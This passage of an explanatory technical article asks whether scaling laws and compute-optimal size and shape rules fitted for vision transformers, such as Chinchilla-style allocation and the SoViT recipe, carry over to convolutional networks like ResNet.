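# Do scaling laws for vision transformers apply to convolutional networks such as ResNet?

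## Scaling laws, vision transformers and residual networks

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that links a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data, or the training compute. Engineers fit the formula to results from small models, then extrapolate to decide how large a model to train with their full budget. For images, the most detailed scaling laws come from vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. ResNet, the standard family of convolutional networks (ConvNets), instead slides small shared filters over the image, so whether the same laws hold for it has to be tested separately.

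Most published scaling rules are for transformers. Most of the papers covered by *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, study them, and *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025) ranks text-generating transformers first and ViTs second among the architectures studied. The models people use are more mixed. In a sample of about 2,200 vision models from the hosting site Hugging Face, *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) found 42.0% transformers, 21.8% ConvNets and 5% hybrids. Hugging Face lists 368,000 downloads for one copy of ResNet-18 and 306,000 for one of ResNet-50, both designs from 2015. These figures don't measure deployment, but many people evidently still have to choose the size of a ConvNet.

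### How the two networks process an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the ViT, a nearly unmodified copy of the transformers that process text. The network cuts the image into square patches, often 16×16 pixels, flattens each one into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length. With 16×16 patches, a 224×224 image yields 14×14 = 196 vectors. The network adds a learned position embedding to each vector, which otherwise would not encode where the patch was in the image.

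The patch vectors then pass through a stack of identical layers, each with two parts. Self-attention updates each patch vector with a weighted mix of information from all the other patches, with weights that depend on their content. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then transforms each vector separately. The vectors keep the same length (the width) throughout, so depth, width and the inner dimension of the MLP define the model's shape. ViT-Base has 12 layers, width 768, MLP dimension 3,072 and 86 million parameters; ViT-Huge has 32 layers, width 1,280, MLP dimension 5,120 and 632 million parameters. Patch size can also be varied. Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of patches, which steeply increases the compute per image but barely changes the parameter count.

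Unlike a vision transformer, a ResNet changes its grid size and number of filters as it gets deeper. Each convolutional layer computes an output value from a small neighbourhood of the layer below, mostly 3×3 positions, and applies the same filter weights everywhere. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, arranged these layers in stages. An opening convolution and a pooling step shrink a 224×224 image to a 56×56 grid, and four stages then work at 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. Whenever the side of the grid halves, the number of filters doubles, which keeps the compute per layer constant. Finally, the network averages over the last grid and classifies the result.

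Each block of two or three layers in a residual network computes a correction F(x) to its input x, and a skip connection adds the input back, giving y = F(x) + x. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this design because deep plain networks trained badly. On the ImageNet benchmark, a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than a plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), but adding skip connections reduced the 34-layer error to 25.03%. They could then train networks of up to 152 layers, but they did not lengthen all stages equally. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, the third stage grows from 6 blocks to 36, while the first and last stay at 3. A "bigger ResNet" can therefore mean more blocks in some stage, more filters, or a larger input image, so a rule about ViT depth and width does not automatically translate to ResNets.

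Two descendants of ResNet, NFNet and ConvNeXt, matter for the evidence on scaling. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) introduced NFNet, a ResNet without batch normalization (the usual rescaling of activations by the statistics of the current batch of images). It clips gradients to keep training stable. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a pure ConvNet made by modernizing a ResNet step by step towards transformer design.

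The deeper difference between the two families is their inductive bias, the assumptions built into an architecture. Every layer of a ConvNet is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn nearly all of this from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when they trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, their ViTs ended a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. This gap disappeared only with 14 million to 300 million training images. The two architectures therefore get different amounts out of a small dataset, but this result doesn't show whether their error also falls at different rates as data grows. A scaling law can separate these two effects.

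### The power law and its floor

In its simplest form the law has one resource x, which may be parameters, data or compute:

L(x) = E + A/x^α

L is the model's loss or error. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x becomes because some images are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. A sets the starting level of the reducible loss, L − E, and the scaling exponent α sets how quickly it falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−α), so an exponent of 0.3 removes about 19% of it. On logarithmic axes, L − E plotted against x is a straight line with slope −α.

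Leaving the floor, E, out of a fit distorts the exponent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted pure power laws without E. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compares the resulting exponent between loss and compute, 0.057, with the 0.178 from a later study that included a floor, and attributes part of the difference to the missing term. Anyone comparing an exponent from a ViT paper with one from a ConvNet paper should first check that both fits have the same form.

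Scaling laws are also less general than the word "law" suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as an empirical regularity over a controlled experimental family. The fitted numbers are specific to one set of models, one dataset and one training recipe.

### The two-variable law and the optimal split

To decide how to spend a budget, model size and data have to appear in the same formula. The usual choice comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

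L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples seen (tokens for text, images for vision). The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. Hoffmann and colleagues had so much text that their models never completed a full pass through it. A typical ImageNet run repeats the same images dozens of times, so D is much larger than the number of distinct images.

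Now suppose that a whole training run costs C = kND FLOPs (arithmetic operations), where k is the cost per parameter per example. For language models k is about 6: a multiplication and an addition for each parameter in the forward pass, and roughly twice that in the backward pass. A ConvNet reuses each filter weight at many positions, so its k is far larger and shifts with the way the network grows. With k constant, D = C/(kN), and the loss depends on N alone:

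L(N) = E + A/N^α + B·(kN/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the second term, but it leaves compute for fewer examples and so raises the third. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the balance condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal allocation, the split with the lowest loss for that budget:

N* = G·(C/k)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/k)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

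So the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of examples as C^(α/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to 1. The irreducible loss does not affect either quantity, and A and B affect only the constants in front. The ratio of α to β determines how growth is divided between model size and data. If error falls slowly with model size (a small α), the model has to grow faster to keep the two penalties in balance. With α = β, size and data both grow as the square root of compute.

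The split is sensitive to small errors in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues' values, α ≈ 0.339 and β ≈ 0.285, give N* ∝ C^0.46, so data should grow a little faster than the model. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the same training runs from the published plots and found that the original optimizer had stopped before converging. Their refit gives α ≈ 0.348 and β ≈ 0.366, hence N* ∝ C^0.51, so the model should grow slightly faster than the data.

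The additive form is an approximation, because it treats the benefit of a larger model as independent of the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured the interaction between model size and data on grids of language-model runs and found it non-zero throughout. Their alternative raises the sum A/N^α + B/D^β to a fitted power before adding E. Raising a quantity to a positive power does not move its minimum, so the formula for the optimal split stays the same, though the fitted values that go into it change. For the largest models and datasets, outside the fitted range, the average prediction error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on one grid but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the other. At the compute of frontier language models, the best ratios of data to parameters predicted by the two laws differ by a factor of 100. The additive law is most reliable near the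 middle of the range of runs used to fit it.

### IsoFLOP curves

One can also find the optimum without fitting the whole surface. For a fixed compute budget, one trains models of several sizes, each on just enough examples to use up the budget. Plotting their final losses against model size gives a U-shaped curve, called the IsoFLOP curve, whose lowest point marks the compute-optimal size for that budget. Smaller models cannot make full use of their long training, and larger ones see too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOPs, fitted a parabola to each curve, and then fitted a power law through the nine minima.

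*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when α and β differ, the true loss curve is lopsided and the vertex of the fitted parabola misses its lowest point. On noise-free data the estimate is off by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent is right and only the constant is wrong. For Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted surface, the constant is off by 4.1% if the model sizes run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. Errors are larger in real experiments, mainly because researchers centre their range of sizes in the wrong place. For Meta's language model Llama 3, Czech and colleagues estimate that the method overshot the best amount of data by about 60%, but that this wasted only 6.5% of the training compute. The loss curve is shallow near its minimum, so a moderate error in model size N wastes little compute. Czech and colleagues also count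 a 2023 study of ViTs by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues among those that used the IsoFLOP method.

### Two answers for one architecture

In the best-documented case, a rule for allocating compute between model size and data did not hold up well when it was remeasured on transformers, which is relevant to whether such rules transfer to ConvNets. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that, for a compute budget C, the optimal language model grows as C^0.73 and its data as C^0.27, so a tenfold increase in compute calls for a model 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, which imply roughly a threefold increase in each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla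 performed better on a wide range of tasks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the newer split is equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for models of GPT-2's size and 4 times for models of PaLM's size.

Both studies used transformers on text. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the results differed because Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the older result and then correcting one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two text datasets. The table gives the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a after each step.

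| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues, before their later adjustment | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter learning-rate warmup for smaller models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Learning rate, batch size and optimizer tuned per model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

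Porian and colleagues found that the decay schedule, the suspected cause, had almost no effect on the exponent. The difference came from a choice about what to count and a training recipe that put the small models at a disadvantage. Pearce and Song reached a compatible conclusion by recomputing Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted law without the embedding parameters (the table that turns words into vectors) and over the small model sizes of the 2020 study, which gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They attribute more of the difference to counting than Porian and colleagues do, but agree that the decay schedule matters little. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which each split is optimal under a different bottleneck. That may be right, but the step-by-step reproduction accounts for the difference without it.

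The kind of counting error also matters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the parameter counts and refitted the law. Multiplying every count by the same factor barely changed the exponent α, but adding or subtracting a constant produced values from 0.199 to 0.481.

A scaling exponent for ConvNets such as ResNet could change noticeably depending on whether the parameter count includes the classifier. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 all end in 2,048 channels, so a classifier for 18,291 classes, the number in one of Google's large image datasets, adds the same roughly 37 million parameters to each. In ResNet-50, the classifier has more parameters than the rest of the network but accounts for only about 1% of the compute per image.

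### The image datasets

Nearly all the evidence on vision scaling comes from two families of labelled photographs.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ILSVRC-2012) | 1.28 million | 1,000 | public |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | about 21,000 | public |
| JFT-300M | about 300 million | 18,291 | internal to Google |

JFT-300M became widely known through *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), which showed that ConvNets pre-trained on it detect objects better than those pre-trained on ImageNet. Google has since enlarged the dataset. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports results with JFT-3B, which has roughly 3 billion images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained NFNets on JFT-4B, which has roughly 4 billion. Researchers outside Google cannot rerun any of these experiments.

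The usual procedure is to pre-train on JFT and then fine-tune on ImageNet. Error on the pre-training task is called upstream error, and error on the later task is called downstream error. The two need not follow the same scaling law, if only because the lowest achievable error differs between the tasks. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that about 20% of JFT-300M labels are incorrect and that the labels are very unevenly distributed, with 2 million images of flowers but fewer than 100 images in each of more than 3,000 classes. No network can predict random label errors, so much of the irreducible loss in a scaling law fitted on JFT comes from the labelling and would be the same for a ViT and a ResNet.

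## The optimal size and shape of vision transformers

The ViT rules that one might borrow for a ResNet come mainly from two Google studies. In 2022, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, measured how error falls as model size, data and compute grow together. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, then worked out how large a ViT should be for a given compute budget, and how to divide that size among depth, width and MLP dimension. Four of their conclusions are candidates for transfer:

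- For the best models at each budget, error follows a power law in training compute that levels off at a floor.
- Small models stop benefiting from more data, so a larger budget calls for a larger model.
- The best parameter count N grows as about C^0.4, which means 2.5 times the parameters for ten times the training compute C.
- The MLP dimension should grow fastest, then depth, then width.

### Error, compute and data

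Zhai and colleagues trained ViTs with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on datasets of 1 million to 3 billion images. The cheapest runs took less than one core-day on Google's TPUv3 chips and the most expensive more than 10,000. The researchers judged each network downstream, by its error on ImageNet, either after fine-tuning the whole network or after fitting only a linear classifier to ten labelled images per class (the 10-shot error). They then fitted a curve to the lowest errors reached at each level of compute:

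L(C) = E + A/(C + d)^α

C is training compute in core-days, E is the error floor, and α is the scaling exponent between error and compute. The constant d flattens the curve at low compute, because even a trivial classifier gets some images right.

| Pre-training images | ImageNet error | E | A | d | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT, up to 3 billion | fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| JFT, up to 3 billion | 10-shot | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
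| ImageNet-21k, up to 13 million | 10-shot | 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.57 | 0.61 |

On the 10-shot curve for JFT, error falls from about 26% at 100 core-days to 15% at 10,000, not far above the floor of 12%. At zero compute the same curve gives an error of 90%, although random guessing among 1,000 classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time. So d corrects the shape of the curve and has little meaning of its own.

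The two 10-shot rows use the same architecture and metric, but the exponent is 0.32 on one dataset and 0.61 on the other. Part of the gap may come from the fit, since a higher floor leaves less reducible error and makes the remaining line steeper. Either way, the architecture alone doesn't determine the exponent. A ResNet might follow a curve of the same form as a ViT, though not necessarily with the same exponent.

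That form also holds outside Google's private data. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) fits it to networks trained on public pairs of images and captions, with 15 combinations of ViT size and patch size as image encoders. The paper compares CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write the captions. A fit to runs on at most 3 billion examples predicted that a large CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion would classify 79.6% of ImageNet correctly without any ImageNet training, and the measured figure was 79.2%. CLIP had the lower error at small compute budgets, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs. Comparing a ViT and a ConvNet at a single budget could also mislead, because their ranking might change at a different one.

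In the same sweep, Zhai and colleagues found evidence that small models cannot benefit from more data. For ViT-Ti/16, with 5.5 million parameters (the number after the slash is the side of a patch in pixels), the error curves for all dataset sizes coincide. ViT-L/16, with 303 million parameters, could not get below 27% 10-shot error on 30 million images but reached 19% on the larger datasets. The largest models still improved when the dataset grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images.

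Larger models also learned more from each image. ViT-Ti/16 had to see nearly 100 times as many images as ViT-L/16 to reach the same 10-shot error, and about 20 times as many to reach the same fine-tuned error. Zhai and colleagues conclude that, with enough data, it is better to train a larger model for fewer steps.

"Small" in these results refers to compute per image as much as to parameters. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 both have about 87 million parameters, but for a 224×224 image ViT-B/32 needs 8.7 billion FLOPs and ViT-B/16 needs 35.1 billion. Zhai and colleagues plot model size in FLOPs and list ViT-B/32 with ViT-Ti/16 among the models that gained nothing from more data. Parameters and compute are even less closely related in a ConvNet, so anyone testing this rule on ResNets has to choose which one to use as the measure of size.

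The 2022 study showed that models should grow with compute, but it gave no formula for how fast and did not optimize their shape. Zhai and colleagues followed earlier advice to enlarge all dimensions by similar amounts. They chose the shapes of their two largest models, ViT-g and ViT-G, at the limit of what fit in the memory of one TPU core, which they found by running many candidate shapes for a few steps without regard to accuracy. They warned that their conclusions might not hold beyond the ViT family.

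### A formula for one dimension at a time

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues start with a single shape dimension x, such as width, and the total training compute t. They model the error as

f(x, t) = αx^(−a) + (βx^b + ξ)t^(−c) + ε

Everything except x and t is a positive constant to fit. The exponents are a, b and c, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used Greek letters. The first term is the penalty for a network that is too small in this dimension, and the second is the penalty for too little training. The second penalty rises with x because a larger network sees fewer images for the same t. The constant ξ covers the part of this penalty that does not depend on x, and ε is the floor.

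With unlimited compute the second term vanishes and leaves an ordinary power law in size. With a fixed network only t varies, and the error follows a power law in compute, or equivalently in the number of images seen. With fixed compute, the two terms trade off along an IsoFLOP curve, and setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives its lowest point:

αa·x^(−a−1) = βb·x^(b−1)·t^(−c)

x* = (αa/βb)^(1/(a+b)) · t^(c/(a+b))

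The best value of the dimension therefore grows as t^s, with s = c/(a + b). Hoffmann and colleagues' law is the special case in which x is the parameter count, ξ is zero and b equals c, so that s reduces to β/(α + β). Leaving b free accounts for dimensions that need different amounts of compute. Doubling the width of a ViT roughly quadruples its attention weights, while doubling the MLP dimension enlarges only the MLPs.

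The fitted value of c was 0.65 ± 0.06 whichever dimension the researchers varied. They take this consistency as support for theories in which the exponent depends only on the data. This value is not comparable with the 0.32 from the 2022 study, because c describes a single fixed network trained for longer, while the 0.32 describes a series of increasingly large networks.

The exponents come from fitting the formula above directly, so the bias that Czech and colleagues found in parabola fits does not apply to them.

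### From the sweeps to a recipe

To estimate s for each dimension, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran what they call a star sweep. The sweep centres on a large network with width 1,968, depth 40 and MLP dimension 6,144. They varied one dimension at a time over six smaller values (8 to 24 layers for depth) and kept the other two at the large network's values, so that only the dimension under study limited performance. They trained each network for 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of 128 images, or 64 million to 256 million images. They fitted seven constants to the 18 runs for each dimension.

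Seven constants are a lot to fit to 18 runs, but the exponents are more reliable than the other constants. Czech and colleagues found that, for the simpler five-constant law, even perfect data barely constrain the coefficients A and B, though they determine the exponents well. The ratio s was also more stable than the fitted a, b and c it is calculated from. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched from 10 labelled images per class to 5 or 25, s hardly changed even when those values did.

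Instead of using the coefficients, the researchers ran a separate grid sweep. They trained small networks with every combination of four widths, four depths and four MLP dimensions, each on 600 million images, and looked for the shape with the lowest error for its compute. The best shape had width 608, depth 10 and MLP dimension 928. They checked that it was not on the edge of the grid, since a better shape could then lie just outside. The whole procedure took 115 experiments, compared with more than 400 for Hoffmann and colleagues, who optimized only the parameter count.

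The last step scales all three dimensions together from this starting shape. When compute grows by a factor of τ, the recipe splits the increase into three equal factors of τ^(1/3), one for each dimension, so each dimension grows by a factor of τ^(s/3).

| Dimension | s, image classification | s, captioning and questions | Growth for 10 times the compute (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP dimension | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.58 times |
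| Depth | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.41 times |
| Width | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.18 times |

The size rule follows from how depth, width and MLP dimension grow with compute, C. A ViT layer has about 4 × width² weights in its attention part and 2 × width × MLP dimension in its MLP. Across all layers, the attention weights therefore grow as C^((0.45 + 2 × 0.22)/3) = C^0.30, and the MLP weights as C^((0.45 + 0.22 + 0.60)/3) = C^0.42. Ten times the compute means 2.0 times the attention weights and 2.7 times the MLP weights. In a network of about 400 million parameters, where the MLPs hold two thirds of the weights, the total grows by a factor of about 2.4, close to the published 2.5.

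With a fixed number of patches, compute per image is roughly proportional to N. If N grows as C^0.4, the number of images seen grows as C^0.6, or fourfold for ten times the compute. Training length therefore takes a larger share of added compute than it does for text, where Hoffmann and colleagues found a roughly even split between model size and training length.

The division by three is somewhat questionable. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues justify fitting each dimension separately by writing the full loss as a sum of such terms. But in that sum each dimension has its own optimum, which grows with the undivided exponent s. The MLP weights would then grow as C^1.27, faster than compute, and with a larger compute budget the model would train on fewer images. Dividing by three avoids this absurd result. The researchers call equal thirds the simplest strategy and say a more sophisticated one might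 do better. So the exponent of 0.4 depends partly on a convention, and the ranking of the three dimensions is better supported than the overall rate of growth.

The recipe also varies the ratio of MLP dimension to width, which ViT designers usually keep fixed at four. The ratio is only 1.5 in the small starting shape and rises with compute, to 2.6 and 3.7 in the two larger shapes tested. The recipe therefore advises growing the MLP first partly because the MLP starts out so narrow.

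### Tests at equal compute

The main test pits a shape-optimized network, SoViT-400m/14, against ViT-g/14 at equal training compute. It has width 1,152, depth 27 and MLP dimension 4,304, against 1,408, 40 and 6,144 for ViT-g/14. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report these results:

| | SoViT-400m/14 | ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 428 million | 1,011 million |
| Images seen in pre-training | 40 billion | 16 billion |
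| ImageNet accuracy, fine-tuned | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet accuracy, 10-shot | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet accuracy, zero-shot | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Question answering (VQAv2) | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| Question answering (GQA) | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Panoptic segmentation (quality score) | 43.7 | 44.8 |

Both networks took 9×10^21 FLOPs to train by the researchers' count. For SoViT-400m/14, this is 225 billion FLOPs per image, about what the forward pass alone requires, so the true training compute is roughly three times the reported figure. This constant factor does not affect the exponents, but it matters when using the published curves to choose a model size for a particular compute budget.

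This result is very useful in practice, since the smaller network needs less than half the compute to classify an image, but it is a less decisive test of the optimum. A network with the best size and shape for its budget should beat one whose designers picked its shape to fit into memory, yet the two tie on ImageNet. The tie is compatible with the rule, but also with a somewhat larger optimum. If both networks lay on one IsoFLOP curve, their equal errors would put the minimum between them, above 428 million parameters. However, they differ in shape and so do not share a curve, and good models are hard to tell apart on ImageNet near 90% accuracy.

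A smaller test gives clearer support. For the compute that ViT-B/14 uses on 4 billion images, the recipe yields SoViT-150m/14, with width 880, depth 18 and MLP dimension 2,320. Its 10-shot accuracy was 78.5%, against 76.6% for ViT-B/14. A control network with the proportions of ViT-B/14 and the size of SoViT-150m/14 scored between the two, so both size and shape contributed. The researchers then made each dimension larger or smaller while keeping total compute fixed, and accuracy dropped, most of all for changes in width. The formula explains the sensitivity to width. A large a + b makes the IsoFLOP curve steep around its minimum and also makes s small, so performance is most sensitive to the dimension that should grow most slowly.

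These two tests also allow a rough check on the size rule. ViT-B/14 needs about 46 billion FLOPs per image, so training it on 4 billion images took about 1/49 of the compute used for SoViT-400m/14. An exponent of 0.4 would make the larger optimized network 4.7 times the size of the smaller one, but it is only about three times the size, which corresponds to an exponent nearer 0.3. The rounded published exponents do not quite reproduce the shapes the researchers built, and 0.4 should not be taken as accurate to the second digit even for ViTs.

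Alabdulmohsin and colleagues repeated the analysis with a small text decoder attached to the ViT, measuring how well the pair wrote captions, read text in images and answered questions. The best shape for a small ViT was different from the one for classification, even though the architecture was the same. But the exponents, which set how fast each dimension grows, were nearly the same as before (0.25 for width, 0.49 for depth and 0.62 for the MLP dimension).

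SoViT-400m/14 did less well on segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a background region. It scored 43.7, much closer to the smaller ViT-L/16 (43.5) than to ViT-g/14 (44.8). The researchers suggest that such tasks may need a model with a different shape. This limitation is also relevant to ResNets, which many people use for detection and segmentation.

### Assumptions that a ConvNet might break

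Alabdulmohsin and colleagues present their method as applicable to neural architectures in general. They describe a network as a list of shape dimensions, and the derivation doesn't depend on the attention mechanism. However, they applied the method only to ViTs, and the exponents depend on conditions that may not hold for a ConvNet.

| Condition | In the ViT study | In a typical ConvNet |
|---|---|---|
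| Unlimited data | at most 600 million images per run in the sweeps, from a pool of 3 billion | often ImageNet, with 1.28 million images seen many times |
| Fixed input grid | 224×224 images in 14×14 patches | image size and downsampling are common scaling choices |
| Three shape dimensions | width, depth and MLP dimension, the same in every layer | several stages, each with its own depth and width |
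| Optimizer | Adam in the main text, its memory-saving relative Adafactor in the appendix | often stochastic gradient descent with momentum |
| Downstream metric | 10-shot ImageNet error after pre-training on JFT | often error on the training task itself |

The MLP dimension is the hardest of these to translate to ResNets. A ViT's MLP expands each vector and then shrinks it again. The nearest counterpart in ResNet-50 is the middle layer of each block, which has fewer channels than the block's input. Growing the MLP dimension first therefore has no obvious equivalent in the original ResNet family.

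Even the ViT study did not keep strictly to its assumption that training images aren't repeated. No run in the sweeps needed to repeat an image, but SoViT-400m/14 trained on 40 billion examples, or about 13 passes through JFT-3B. The network was still good, which suggests that moderate repetition does no great harm.

### Limited data

The size and shape rules may not hold when training data are limited. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) compares ViT-L with the larger ViT-g, both trained only on ImageNet with DINOv2, a method that learns from images without labels. ViT-g was no better at classification. On a test of matching corresponding points between images, it scored about 47.2%, against 47.3% for ViT-L/14, even after three times as many training steps. With this amount of data, neither the extra parameters nor the extra compute improved results.

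The advice to favour the MLP can also fail. *Parameter Reduction Improves Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that ViT-B/16 reached slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, and trained more stably, when its layers shared MLP weights or had narrower MLPs. This fits the grid sweep on JFT, where the best small network had an MLP only 1.5 times as wide as its vectors. The result conflicts with the growth rule only if one starts from ViT-B and enlarges its MLP further.

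The evidence on depth is weaker. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, reports that deeper ViTs often do worse than shallower ones on ImageNet. In ViT-L, the additional layers coincided with more mixing of information between patches but not with better performance. However, the study compares ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L. In their standard forms, the first two have the same depth and all three differ in width, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth, unlike the star sweep.

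All three results concern ViTs, so a ResNet may stop benefiting from added size at a different point. But they show that the published exponents apply to training with abundant data, which most people training on ImageNet do not have.

### Patch size

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used 14×14 patches throughout. They later adapted SoViT-400m to a range of patch sizes and found that it kept its advantage over the other ViTs. However, they note that another patch size might still be compute-optimal.

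Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, treated patch size as a separate scaling dimension. They trained networks on ImageNet and found that accuracy rose each time they shrank the patches, down to single pixels. For a ViT-Base on 64×64 images, accuracy rose from 68.2% with 16×16 patches to 76.9% with 8×8, 80.1% with 4×4, 80.8% with 2×2 and 81.3% with single pixels. For 224×224 images, they used Adventurer, an architecture whose computation grows only linearly with the number of patches. Its accuracy rose from 82.6% with 196 patches to 84.6% with 50,176.

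The gain from smaller patches comes from finer detail in the input, not just from the extra computation. Wang and colleagues tested this with a ViT-Base on 128×128 images. Keeping the large patches and lengthening the sequence by interpolating between them added only 0.1 points, while real 4×4 patches, which give a sequence of the same length, added 4.2 points.

These results don't establish a compute-optimal patch size, because the networks with small patches used far more compute. One ImageNet epoch at 224×224 took a ViT-Base 0.36 GPU-hours with 16×16 patches, 1.86 with 8×8, 80 with 2×2 and 968 with single pixels. Measured in FLOPs, ViT-Base/8 was about as compute-efficient as ViT-Large/16. Smaller patches were the better use of compute only at higher budgets, where adding parameters no longer helped. With 1.28 million training images, that point comes early. The balance between smaller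 patches and more parameters could be different on JFT, where large models keep improving.

Newer architectures change how much compute small patches require. According to *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026), a standard ViT runs out of memory at roughly 4×4 patches, although efficient attention code can allow smaller ones. With 2×2 patches, pure attention needs about six times the FLOPs of the long-convolution network that the paper proposes. The best patch size thus depends on how a layer's compute grows with the number of positions. This growth is linear in a ConvNet because each filter covers a small neighbourhood, so a finer grid adds relatively less compute than in a ViT.

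### Other transformer studies of size and shape

*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) compared ways of enlarging a ViT by how many randomly labeled training images the network could fit. It reports that enlarging depth or width alone could be suboptimal, but that the SoViT recipe and uniform scaling gave only slightly different results. This does not contradict the gain of SoViT-150m/14, because fitting random labels is not the same as classifying new images, but it suggests that the gain does not come from greater capacity to memorize.

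For language models, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives that the optimal ratio of width to depth approaches a constant as models grow. In the ViT recipe, the ratio keeps falling, from 61 in the starting shape to 49 in SoViT-150m and 43 in SoViT-400m. If the optimal ratio can scale differently in two kinds of transformer, the ViT ratio may be a poor default for a ConvNet.

Two 2026 studies of image transformers find that model size should grow faster than C^0.4. *Chimera* (2026) fits scaling laws to transformers that generate images by gradually removing noise, and finds that compute should be split almost evenly between model size and training data. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on JFT-300M to predict images one pixel at a time, and measured IsoFLOP curves with 35 runs at each of three resolutions. At 32×32 pixels,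 the best model size grew as C^0.56 for ImageNet classification and as C^0.49 for completing half-hidden images. The fit predicted 46.39% accuracy for a run with five times the compute, which reached 46.41%.

These networks differ from a standard ViT in their training objective and input, so their exponents do not replace the 0.4, but they suggest that 0.4 is not a constant of image recognition. Yan and colleagues forecast that, for classification, a model with ten times the compute should have 2.9 times the parameters at 16×16 pixels, 3.4 times at 32×32 and 4.6 times at 64×64, or exponents of about 0.46, 0.53 and 0.66. The architecture, dataset and fitting method were the same at all three resolutions. ConvNet designers routinely enlarge the input image along with the network, so a size exponent fitted at one resolution may not hold at another.

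## Parameters and compute in a convolutional network

In the rule that a ViT's size should grow as C^0.4, size means parameter count. This works for ViTs because, at a fixed patch size, their compute per image is roughly proportional to their parameter count. In a ResNet, two layers that need the same compute can differ 64-fold in parameters, so applying the rule to ResNets first requires choosing how to measure size.

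### Counting weights and operations

A convolutional layer with k×k filters (k is now the side of a filter, no longer the cost per parameter), Cin input channels and Cout output channels has

weights = k² · Cin · Cout

apart from a few bias terms. The layer applies each weight once at every position of its output grid, so a grid of H×W positions takes

multiply-adds = k² · Cin · Cout · H · W

A multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs.

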